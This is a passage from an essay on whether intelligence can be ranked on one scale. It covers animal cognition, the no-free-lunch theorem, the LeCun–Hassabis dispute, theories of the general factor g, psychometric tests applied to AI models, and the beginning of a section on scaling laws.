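Kelly challenged people who believe intelligence has a single dimension to rank eight animals by it, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. He knew of no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A post in The New Atlantis supported his view, noting that dogs respond to people's gestures and tone of voice in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools in ways that dogs cannot. Asking which of the three is most intelligent is, in the post's words, "not really a meaningful question".

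Psychologists had this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell blamed the lack of theory in comparative psychology, the study of behaviour across species, on the *scala naturae*, the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top. Researchers would compare a fish, a rat and a monkey as if they were stages on the way to humans, although no living rat is the ancestor of any monkey. *It's just evolution* (Brodbeck and Brodbeck, 2015) lists Hodos and Campbell's paper among several that criticised comparing species merely for the sake of comparison.

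Kelly makes the same point with a circular tree of life, which places humans on the rim beside cockroaches, clams and bacteria, all equally evolved. This refutes the idea that evolution progresses towards humans. But it doesn't show that species can't be ranked by ability. Blue whales and squirrels have also been evolving for the same length of time, and blue whales are still heavier. Finding out whether animals differ in intelligence requires testing them.

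The psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed tests of animal intelligence and concluded that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, and that only language sets humans apart (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*). He attributed apparent differences to context, such as a task that suits one animal's senses better than another's. Most commentators rejected his view, but it is hard to refute because a defender can always blame an animal's failure on the test.

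Other researchers have looked for a general factor within one species, as Spearman did among schoolboys. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) describes experiments in which mice that did well on one of five learning tasks tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance. Most bird species tested gave similar results, but the results for song sparrows required two factors. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) adds that a general factor has also been reported in dogs and non-human primates, and puts its typical share of the variance at about 40 per cent.

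Forty per cent is less than it sounds. Suppose that five tasks have equal variance and that every pair of them correlates at only 0.25. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, then accounts for

(1 + 4 × 0.25)/5 = 40 per cent.

If the tasks had nothing in common, a single factor would still account for 20 per cent of the variation in scores. The samples are also often small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* (2019) cites three earlier studies, typically of fewer than 20 animals, in which 26 of 45 correlations were below 0.25. With 20 animals, two unrelated tasks will show a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about one time in twenty.

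Even a solid general factor in mice would describe only how mice differ from one another. Ranking species requires comparisons between them, and the evidence from these is mixed. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) reports that primates that innovate more also tend to use tools more and to learn more from each other. Chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys account for 96 per cent of recorded tool use, and their rates remain far above the primate average after correction for how much researchers have studied each group. This looks like a general ability, but it doesn't follow the old ladder, because capuchins are among the top tool users and gorillas, which are much more closely related to us, are not. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) also notes that such correlations across species may not come from shared mechanisms.

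Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world, but far better than both ape species on social tasks. If humans simply had more of one general capacity than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. *A Modular Mind?* (2012), which compares seven primate species, also found differences in particular domains, and one factor was not enough to explain the chimpanzees' scores.

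Herrmann's results are evidence against a common cause of performance on physical and social tasks, but they still allow a ranking. A child who equals a chimpanzee at physical tasks and beats it at social ones has the higher average whenever social tasks are given some weight. The evidence from animals refutes the general idea that species can be placed on a single scale, running from mouse to chimpanzee to human, on which machines can be placed too. Some pairs of species can still be ranked on a given set of tasks, but nobody has shown how to rank others, such as a parrot and an octopus.

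### No free lunch

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that nothing has general intelligence. He based this on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and ours in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

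A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose every day is either sunny or rainy, and forecasters see three days of weather and predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences of four days. Anna always predicts the same weather as the day before, and she is right in 8 of them. Ben always predicts the opposite, and he is right in the other 8. Any rule is right in exactly 8, because each three-day opening can be followed by sun or rain, and the forecast matches only one of them.

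If the weather changes at most once, 8 sequences remain: SSSS, SSSR, SSRR, SRRR, and the same four with sun and rain exchanged. Anna is right in 6 of them and Ben in 2. They tied before only because the patternless sequences counted as much as the others.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that all search methods do equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling any problem in the set produces another problem in the set. If the task is to find the highest point on a map, then for every map of real hills, the set must also include every rearrangement of its altitudes, even those that put a summit next to a seabed. Walking uphill is a good strategy on real hills but useless on nearly all of the scrambled maps. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely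 to satisfy the condition.

David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, does not think that all problems are equally likely either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he imagines two scientists who test several methods on fresh data. The first adopts the method that did best, and the second adopts the method that did worst. Across all possible problems, the second scientist wins as often as the first. So if the theorem were a good reason to dismiss general intelligence, it would be an equally good reason to stop testing theories.

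But Wolpert also warns that it isn't enough to reply that the real world has structure, because this does not tell us which algorithm suits that structure. A defender of general intelligence has to show that one learner can exploit the patterns in many kinds of problem.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer some evidence of this. At most about one string of bits in 500 can be compressed by ten bits or more, so almost every possible dataset is noise with nothing to learn. But real datasets compress well. The researchers took tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. GPT-3 and even untrained language models favoured simple sequences of numbers. Goldblum and colleagues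 conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can solve a wide range of problems.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* ranks several predictors by generality. Each must predict the flips of a coin that may be biased.

- A fixed rule gives heads a 73 per cent chance every time, whatever has happened so far.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads in a row it says 5/6.
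- A person can also spot patterns in time. If the flips go heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a one in three chance of heads, while a person soon knows what comes next.
- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer could run, weighs every program that might have produced the sequence and favours the short ones.

Strictly speaking, neither the fixed rule nor Laplace's rule dominates the other. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed rule does better, because Laplace's rule has to estimate that figure from the flips. If we score each rule by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result, the fixed rule's expected lead after 200 flips is only about 3 bits. If the coin instead lands heads 7 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule has an expected lead of about 280 bits. The fixed rule leads overall only if we give the first coin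 more than 90 times the weight of the second. When the leads differ this much, the choice of weights hardly matters, although we do need to know how large the leads are.

Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that the part of our brain that controls movement may be too specialised to control an octopus's eight arms. But he would expect people to learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. People have also walked on the Moon, though natural selection did nothing to prepare them for it. Yudkowsky adds that we have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and tells Chollet to "call it what you like" if he does not want to call this a gap in intelligence.

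The no-free-lunch theorem thus rules out a ranking over all possible problems, much as Leike and Hutter's result does for all computable environments. The theorem still allows a ranking on the problems that people and machines actually face.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute over generality resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that humans only seem general to themselves and offered chess as proof, saying "We suck." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

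Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

This argument proves too little, because a pocket calculator with a programming mode and unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, given enough time. Kelly made a similar objection in 2017, pointing out that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. Hassabis's better argument was that, although Magnus Carlsen may play chess worse than a computer, people invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

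LeCun and three colleagues responded at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people have finite time, memory and attention, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. They also argue that specialists outperform generalists, since a system that spreads its resources over more tasks has less for each. An AI that has to both predict how proteins fold and do laundry is unlikely to match the best specialist at either.

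That may well be true, but a machine can lose to specialist machines at every task and still beat every human. Such a machine might also contain its own specialists, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge when they describe models that send different queries to different parts of the network.

Their own goal for the field shows that the risk debate depends little on the word "general". They propose aiming for an AI that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that we cannot do. This goal is at least as demanding as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, except that the machine may have to learn each task first. They want to measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. Speed has a unit and a true zero, but some skills take longer to learn than others, so calculating an overall speed again requires weighting the skills. They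 leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

LeCun objects to treating humans as the standard of generality. That isn't an argument against ranking machines and people, and he ranks machines above people himself in his favourite example, that computers are far better than Carlsen at chess.

### From narrow tasks to general ability

Kurzweil expected "narrow AI", programs that each do one job, to become gradually less narrow until it matched the breadth of human abilities. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to believe that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Borrowing a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, she wrote that treating each success on a narrow task as a step towards general AI is like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

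Chess programs fit the comparison well. They passed the best human player in 1997, but getting better at chess since then has not given them any other ability. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

The case of Go is less clear. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game from only the rules and surpassed human knowledge of it in three days. In 2017, Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system could not surpass human reasoning in a similar way. The general systems that followed began as networks trained to predict text, not as Go programs, so skill at Go was a poor measure of the distance to general AI. But their developers later also trained them by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero had been, so the method proved useful beyond Go.

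Several of the critics' examples are now out of date. Mitchell listed conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines, and language models now do it routinely. She opened her paper with failed predictions that self-driving cars would arrive by 2020, and driverless taxis have since begun to carry paying passengers in several cities. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has contrasted AI, which needs enormous datasets, with children, who can learn a new kind of animal from a few pictures in a storybook. Current models can also learn a new word or task from a few examples, although only after training on far more language than any child will ever hear.

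Chollet's evidence from 2017 is also out of date. He described the AI of the time as "hyper specialized" in tasks such as playing Go or classifying images, but a single model can now write software, translate and describe a photograph. Kelly wrote in the same year that he could find no measure on which AI's performance was growing exponentially, but time horizons are now such a measure. The examples that have held up best involve bodies. In December 2025, LeCun was still complaining that robots cannot do what any cat can.

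Mitchell's objection is sound when applied to measurement. We cannot infer how far a system has come from its record on one task, because progress may not follow a single path. But the objection does not rule out ranking machines against humans. A system that acquires one human skill after another can end up with all of them, in any order, and people could confirm this by checking the skills.

### Strange intelligence

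Machines would have to pass through a human level to become smarter than us if intelligence were a single quantity, but not if it consists of many abilities. They passed us at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and there may never be a day when they are our equals at everything. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI, including chatbots, that is superhuman in some ways and deficient in others. Building on her work, Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because AI combines great insight with errors that few people would make.

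They also expect every attempt at a single scale to fail. Any such scale has to weight different kinds of task, and its formula might also include a penalty so that brilliance at one kind could not make up for incompetence at another important kind. If one formula, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, Model Y, that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

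This is a strong argument against measurement, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than we are "by almost any plausible metric". If nearly all plausible metrics give the same ranking, that ranking isn't arbitrary, even though the number attached to it would be. Model X and Model Y may rank the intelligence of a chatbot and a lawyer differently and still rank both above a pocket calculator.

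A mistake that no human would make does not by itself show that a machine is far below us on a single scale of intelligence. Some image classifiers can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers fooled by subtly altered images were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Likewise, a high test score does not by itself show that a machine has broad intelligence. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but these tests sample a few kinds of puzzle, and skill at those puzzles may go with wider abilities in people without doing so in a machine.

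Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually everything. They expect us to keep some advantages as long as machines and brains work differently. They may be right, but those advantages might not be the ones that would protect us. A system that outdid every human at strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers could be extremely dangerous even if it were bad at counting and could not fold a shirt. Schneider warns that people may be caught off guard if they wait for an AI that acts just like us as a sign that superintelligence is near.

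## Does the general factor found in people carry over to machines?

People who are good at number puzzles also tend to have large vocabularies, because scores on different mental tests correlate. Guessing one ability from another therefore beats chance over many people, though the guess is often wrong for an individual. Whether such guesses work for machines depends partly on why they work for people.

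Psychologists hardly dispute the correlations. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, call them one of the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. The general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Psychologists do disagree about where the correlations come from.

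### Four theories of *g*

Spearman thought that each score was the sum of a general ability, an ability specific to the test, and some noise. If so, scores on different tests should be uncorrelated among people with the same general ability. This was roughly true of his schoolboys but turned out to be false in larger datasets. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with rotating shapes in the mind. Later psychologists therefore added group factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and treated *g* as what these have in common.

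The psychologist Arthur Jensen, who wrote the best-known modern defence of this view in 1998, called *g* a "source of variance in performance", meaning that people's scores differ because they differ in *g*. But nobody knows what *g* is. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) mention brain size, working memory and the brain's processing speed as candidates, and note that a century of research has not produced a consensus. Tredoux (2025), who defends Spearman, puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence in adults at about 0.4, so brain size accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variance in intelligence.

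During the First World War, Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that the correlations between test scores do not require a common cause. He supposed that the mind has many small elements, which he later called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them.

Suppose there are 100 elements, and that people vary in each of them independently, with a variance of 1. One test draws on 50 elements at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. A second test draws on its own random 50, of which 25, on average, are also in the first test. The covariance of the two scores equals the number of shared elements, and the variance of each score is 50, so

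correlation = 25/√(50 × 50) = 0.5

The overlap varies by chance, but it will usually be between 20 and 30 elements, which gives a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6. If we make ten tests this way, there is less than one chance in ten that even a single element belongs to all of them. A factor analysis will still find a general factor that accounts for about half of the variance, as in real intelligence tests.

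Thomson's model also reproduces the pattern that persuaded Spearman. If one test draws on 80% of the elements and another on 20%, their expected correlation is √0.8 × √0.2 = 0.4. Every correlation is a product of this kind, so dividing one test's correlations by another's gives a constant ratio, much like the one in the schoolboys' results. Thomson's doubts about *g* did not stop him from testing. According to *An intelligent Scotland*, a lecture on his life and work, his one-room research group distributed more than a million tests in a single year.

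Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas under sampling theory the decline should be more general. They also pointed out that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, although under the theory a narrow test should draw on few elements. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure how solid this evidence is.

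In 2006, van der Maas and others proposed a third theory, mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to reason, and a child who reasons well finds it easier to work out what new words mean. The theory uses equations that ecologists developed for species that benefit from each other. With two abilities, *x* and *y*, the equation for the first is

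d*x*/d*t* = *ax*(*K* + *My* − *x*)/*K*

where *K* is the level that *x* would reach on its own, *M* is the amount of help it gets from *y*, and *a* sets the speed of growth. The equation for *y* has the same form.

Growth stops when *x* = *K* + *My*. Suppose that *M* is 0.25 for both abilities. Without help from the other ability, Clara would reach 15 in both vocabulary and reasoning, while David would reach 15 in vocabulary but only 7.5 in reasoning. With that help, Clara reaches 20 in both, and David reaches 18 in vocabulary and 12 in reasoning. David's vocabulary ends up lower than Clara's because his reasoning is weaker. If the two values of *K* vary independently and have equal variance across a population, vocabulary and reasoning still correlate at 0.47.

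Two studies provide some direct evidence for this kind of help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested most of them about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies were observational, so good schooling or some other influence may explain part of the result.

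A fourth theory is that most tests share a bottleneck. Kovacs and Conway published this process overlap theory in 2016 and summarise it in *What Is IQ?* (2019). Each kind of test draws on its own specific processes, but most tests also draw on executive processes, which keep a person's attention on the task. If these are weak, the person will do badly at almost everything. Repeating a list of digits backwards, for example, correlates more strongly with *g* than repeating it forwards.

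The theory also explains why test scores correlate less among people who score highly. Once their attention is good enough, their results depend mainly on specific abilities. Kovacs and Conway do not identify *g* with attention, because they think there are several executive processes, none of which needs to be involved in every test. They accept that psychologists still know too little about what these processes are.

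We cannot determine which theory is right from the correlations alone. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. A simple version of mutualism also predicts exactly the same correlations as a single common cause. More than one of the theories may be partly true.

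### Gould, Shalizi and their critics

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on *g* in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, or treating an abstraction as a physical object. The New Atlantis quotes his objection to the belief that intelligence is "an immutable thing in the head" and applies that objection to people who think that AI has, or will have, general intelligence.

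The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, gave the objection a mathematical form. If all the scores in a set correlate positively, factor analysis will always find a general factor, whatever caused the correlations. Shalizi generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance.

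Shalizi also ran a larger version of Thomson's model, with eleven tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of the abilities were involved in every test. A single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people, and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations. (The average over a thousand new simulations was lower, at 29 per cent.)

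Some people reply that *g* must be real because it is partly heritable. Shalizi answers that height and blood fat level are both heritable, so their sum is too, but the sum is still meaningless.

Shalizi does not think the mind works like this simulation. Real IQ tests fail the check that the simulated tests passed. There might also be a single cause of mental performance, even if factor analysis gives us no evidence for it.

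*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply on a pseudonymous blog, argues that Shalizi leaves out the best evidence for *g*. Defenders of *g* often point out that a psychologist who devised a set of mental tests that did not correlate would become famous, and that nobody has managed it. This shows that the correlations don't come only from choosing tests that agree. But it doesn't show that the correlations have a single cause, because any two tests would also correlate if they drew on the same pool of elements or passed through the same bottleneck.

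Tredoux argues that Thomson cut general ability into pieces rather than getting rid of it. Each element can contribute to any test, so the elements are "a gaggle of little gs", and treating many of them as real things is no better than treating one that way. This is partly right. In the example with 100 elements, the sum of a person's elements would correlate with every test at about 0.71, so people with a higher total would tend to do better on all of them.

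A total is not a common cause, however. Improving a common cause would raise all of a person's scores, while training that improves one element raises scores only on the tests that draw on that element, which in the example is half of them. Kovacs and Conway make a similar distinction when they compare *g* to socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and social position. A high income contributes to a person's high socioeconomic status rather than resulting from it.

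*g* can still be useful as an index. Kovacs and Conway report that if IQ tests are varied enough, the general factors from different sets of tests are identical. Gould's criticism is therefore fair against someone who infers from the correlations that there must be one thing in the head, but it does not apply to someone who uses *g* to summarise scores or predict exam results. The distinction matters for AI because only a common cause would let engineers improve every ability by improving one thing.

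### Why *g* might not transfer

The four theories suggest different reasons why a machine's abilities might, or might not, rise together.

| Theory | Why people's scores correlate | When a machine's abilities would rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One attribute affects every score | One property of the machine affects all its abilities |
| Sampling | Tests draw on some of the same elements | Its tasks use many of the same components |
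| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Learning one skill makes it easier to learn others |
| Process overlap | Weak attention holds back many abilities | A weakness such as losing track of instructions affects many tasks |

Whether a machine meets these conditions depends on how engineers build it. A pocket calculator meets none of them, because its ability to multiply does not help it do anything else. A language model could meet several, and we can find out which only by testing its abilities.

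The human evidence cannot show whether *g* carries over to machines, because *g* describes how people differ from one another. Nearly everyone has a working memory and can speak a language. Anything that everyone has to the same degree cannot show up in *g*, even if it is essential for doing well on every test. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess, where differences in training may explain why some people play better than others but explain little about how anyone plays. For the same reason, finding one factor in the differences between people does not mean that each brain has a module for general intelligence, or that a machine would need one.

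A second problem is that a test may not measure the same thing in people and in machines. Imagine two rooms, one with a Celsius thermometer that reads 40 and another with a Fahrenheit thermometer that reads 50. The room with the higher reading is colder, because 50 degrees Fahrenheit is 10 degrees Celsius. We can compare the rooms only because we know how to convert from one scale to the other:

Fahrenheit reading = 32 + 1.8 × Celsius reading

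Psychologists describe a test question in much the same way. The expected score is a starting value plus some multiple of the trait the question is supposed to measure. If the starting value and the multiplier are the same in two groups, the question has measurement invariance. If either differs, a higher score in one group need not mean more of the trait. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

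Language models fail this condition on questionnaires. Meyer and colleagues, as reported in *GYROval* (2026), compared how people and 56 language models responded to 29 psychological questionnaires. These contain opposing statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other as well, with correlations between +0.61 and +0.81.

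Results like these can be hard to spot. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three language models took a standard personality test. Some of their answers looked reliable by the usual measure of consistency but did not group into the five traits the test is meant to measure.

This evidence concerns personality and values. Intelligence tests have right answers, so a model can't get a high score just by agreeing with everything. Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding a standard, since many surveys lack it even when comparing people from different countries. Still, the results show that we can't assume a test measures the same trait in a machine as in a person.

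Many comparisons in the argument about AI risk don't need this assumption. We need invariance when we use a test score as evidence of something else, such as general reasoning ability. To find out whether a machine can break into a computer network, we can have it try under controlled conditions. This test works even if the machine and a human hacker rely on different traits.

### IQ tests for machines

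In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to let their programs take IQ tests. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a very simple program had already done well on such tests in 2003. An undergraduate wrote it in a quarter of a semester's work, with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words.

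The program scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests. It could continue series such as 3, 6, 12, 24 and find prefixes or suffixes that completed several words, and its scores on other kinds of question were calculated as if it had guessed at random. It had only the skills its programmer had given it, and nobody thought it was intelligent.

Examiners could respond by dropping the questions that are easy for machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that the test would then become a CAPTCHA, like the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. It would measure whether the test taker is human, and examiners would have to make it harder every few years as machines improved.

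Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argue that machines cannot have an IQ in the usual sense. An IQ shows where someone stands in a population, and they call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous" because programmers can write whatever machines they like. A programmer could write one that answers every hard question correctly and every easy one wrongly. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, add that nobody would know how to interpret an IQ of 20 or 524 in a machine. They also ask whether quick reactions, which go with intelligence in people, should count as a sign of intelligence in a computer.

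Hernández-Orallo had earlier tried to design a test that did not depend on a population. In the C-test, the difficulty of a series is the length of the shortest program that generates it. People who did well on it also tended to do well on IQ tests. But the simple program from 2003 could also solve some of the hard series and score slightly better than people overall. Even if we can measure precisely how hard a question is, we can't infer what else a machine can do from its ability to answer that question.

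Current language models are harder to dismiss than the program from 2003, because nobody wrote them for IQ tests, and the same model can also write software or translate a novel. But a model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles in training. Besold and colleagues note that practice helps people too, though only to a limited extent. We can't assume that the same limit applies to machines.

There are now hundreds of language models with similar designs, so researchers can calculate correlations between their scores on different tests. That partly answers the objection that there is no population of machines to study. But any general factor they found would describe those models, and might not hold for chess programs, robots or whatever developers build next.

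### A useful but fuzzy idea

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, argued in 2023 that it makes sense to call some machines more intelligent than others without settling what *g* is. He compared intelligence to physical strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, and we can say that one person is stronger than another without believing that strength is a separate substance. Likewise, scores on the maths and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72. He thought AI further supported his view, since developers had improved many abilities together by giving one general design more data and computing power.

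A critic replied by imagining a "football quotient", which combines scores for dribbling, shooting and other skills. It would be a fairly good measure of how well people play, and might help predict who is good at basketball. If the test also included a written paper on the rules, people who did well on that paper would probably be better players than average. But GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, could have done extremely well on the paper and would have scored nothing on the pitch, while a trained monkey might have done the opposite.

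The critic's explanation was that nearly all people share a basic design, including vision, memory and control over their bodies, whereas AI systems can be built very differently. It is reasonable to call GPT-4 more intelligent than GPT-2, because they are versions of the same kind of system. But the critic thought it made little sense to ask whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is smarter.

Some examples in this exchange are out of date. The critic complained that GPT-4 had no long-term memory, so it could pass a law exam but could not represent a client over several meetings. Current AI agents keep notes, use other software and can often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers achieved this partly by making general models more capable, as Scott Alexander's view would suggest. They also added memory and tools, which fits the critic's view that abilities depend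 on a system's parts.

Another reader accepted that AI systems may not have a *g* like ours, but suggested that computing power might play the same role. One person's neurons all have much the same design, which may differ slightly from person to person. If a better design helps every part of the brain, this could explain why *g* correlates with something as simple as quick reactions. More computing power might similarly improve everything a model does.

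If this is right, computing power resembles Jensen's common cause more closely than anything psychologists have found in the brain, because engineers can increase it and see which abilities improve. But more computing power does not turn a chess program into a general system. Computing power can work like *g* only in systems that already learn many kinds of task. Even in those systems, some abilities may improve much more than others.

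The same reader thought the argument for an intelligence explosion would be only slightly weaker if intelligence were a bundle of abilities. That seems right if computing power improves all the abilities needed for AI research.

### IQ, eugenics and the ranking of people

Some critics object to ranking minds because of what people have done with such rankings. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who suggested that mental ability might be general and partly inherited, also coined the word "eugenics". In the early twentieth century, American eugenicists argued that people with low scores on intelligence tests should be sterilised by force. More than thirty states passed sterilisation laws, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927.

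The philosopher Stephen Cave connected this history to AI in "The Problem with Intelligence" (2020). He argued that for centuries people in power had used claims about intelligence to justify the rule of men over women and of colonisers over the colonised. Anyone who grows up with the idea that the most intelligent should rule may readily imagine a more intelligent machine ruling over us. Cave thought this association helps explain the fear of superintelligence.

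Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, went further in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). They argued that the goal of building artificial general intelligence has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, by way of movements such as transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain common among people who pursue this goal.

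Even if these accounts of where the ideas came from are correct, they do not refute the risk argument. A machine that could break into power stations would be just as dangerous if the people warning about it had bad reasons for doing so. But if people expected intelligent machines to gain power only because they were used to hearing that the intelligent should rule, they would have no good reason to expect it. Anyone making the argument therefore needs separate evidence that particular abilities, such as strategy or hacking, would give a machine power.

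Cave's history is relevant to that question. If rulers claimed to be more intelligent to justify power they had gained by other means, their success is little evidence of whether intelligence leads to power. But it isn't evidence that intelligence is useless for gaining power either.

Ranking abilities is also different from ranking worth. The eugenicists thought that people with low scores mattered less. The New Atlantis, though hostile to the idea of *g*, accepts that there is "no logical link" between believing in it and grading people's value. The risk argument depends on separating the two, because the orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals. People who measure worth by intelligence would have to conclude that a superintelligent machine matters more than any human, which is a good reason to reject their view.

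Apart from their argument about eugenics, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system for safety if they know what it is supposed to do, but that nobody can properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that researchers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead. This is a serious objection to building artificial general intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that such a system would be harmless.

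Shalizi, a critic of *g*, found the political views of its inventor, Spearman, "both abhorrent and stupid", but he likewise did not count them against the theory. He rejected Spearman's original version because it made a clear prediction about test scores that larger datasets showed to be wrong.

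## How did the scaling of AI models revive a single measure?

### Loss and computing power

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models improve with size in an unusually regular way. The paper showed developers that they could pay for a predictable improvement in a single number, which measures how well a model predicts text.

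A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The model's loss on a text, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After reading the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is one of the values averaged. The value is 0.69 if the probability was one half, 1.39 if it was one quarter, and 0 if it was one. Apart from the sign, the loss is the logarithmic score that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend for forecasters.

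Kaplan's group found that when developers spend computing power efficiently, loss follows a power law:

loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by about 0.89, so three such increases reduce a loss of 1 to about 0.71. Similar laws held for the amount of training text and for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The programming podcast CoRecursive presents the charts under the heading "Why Throwing GPUs at It Just Worked" (GPUs are the chips that train these models).

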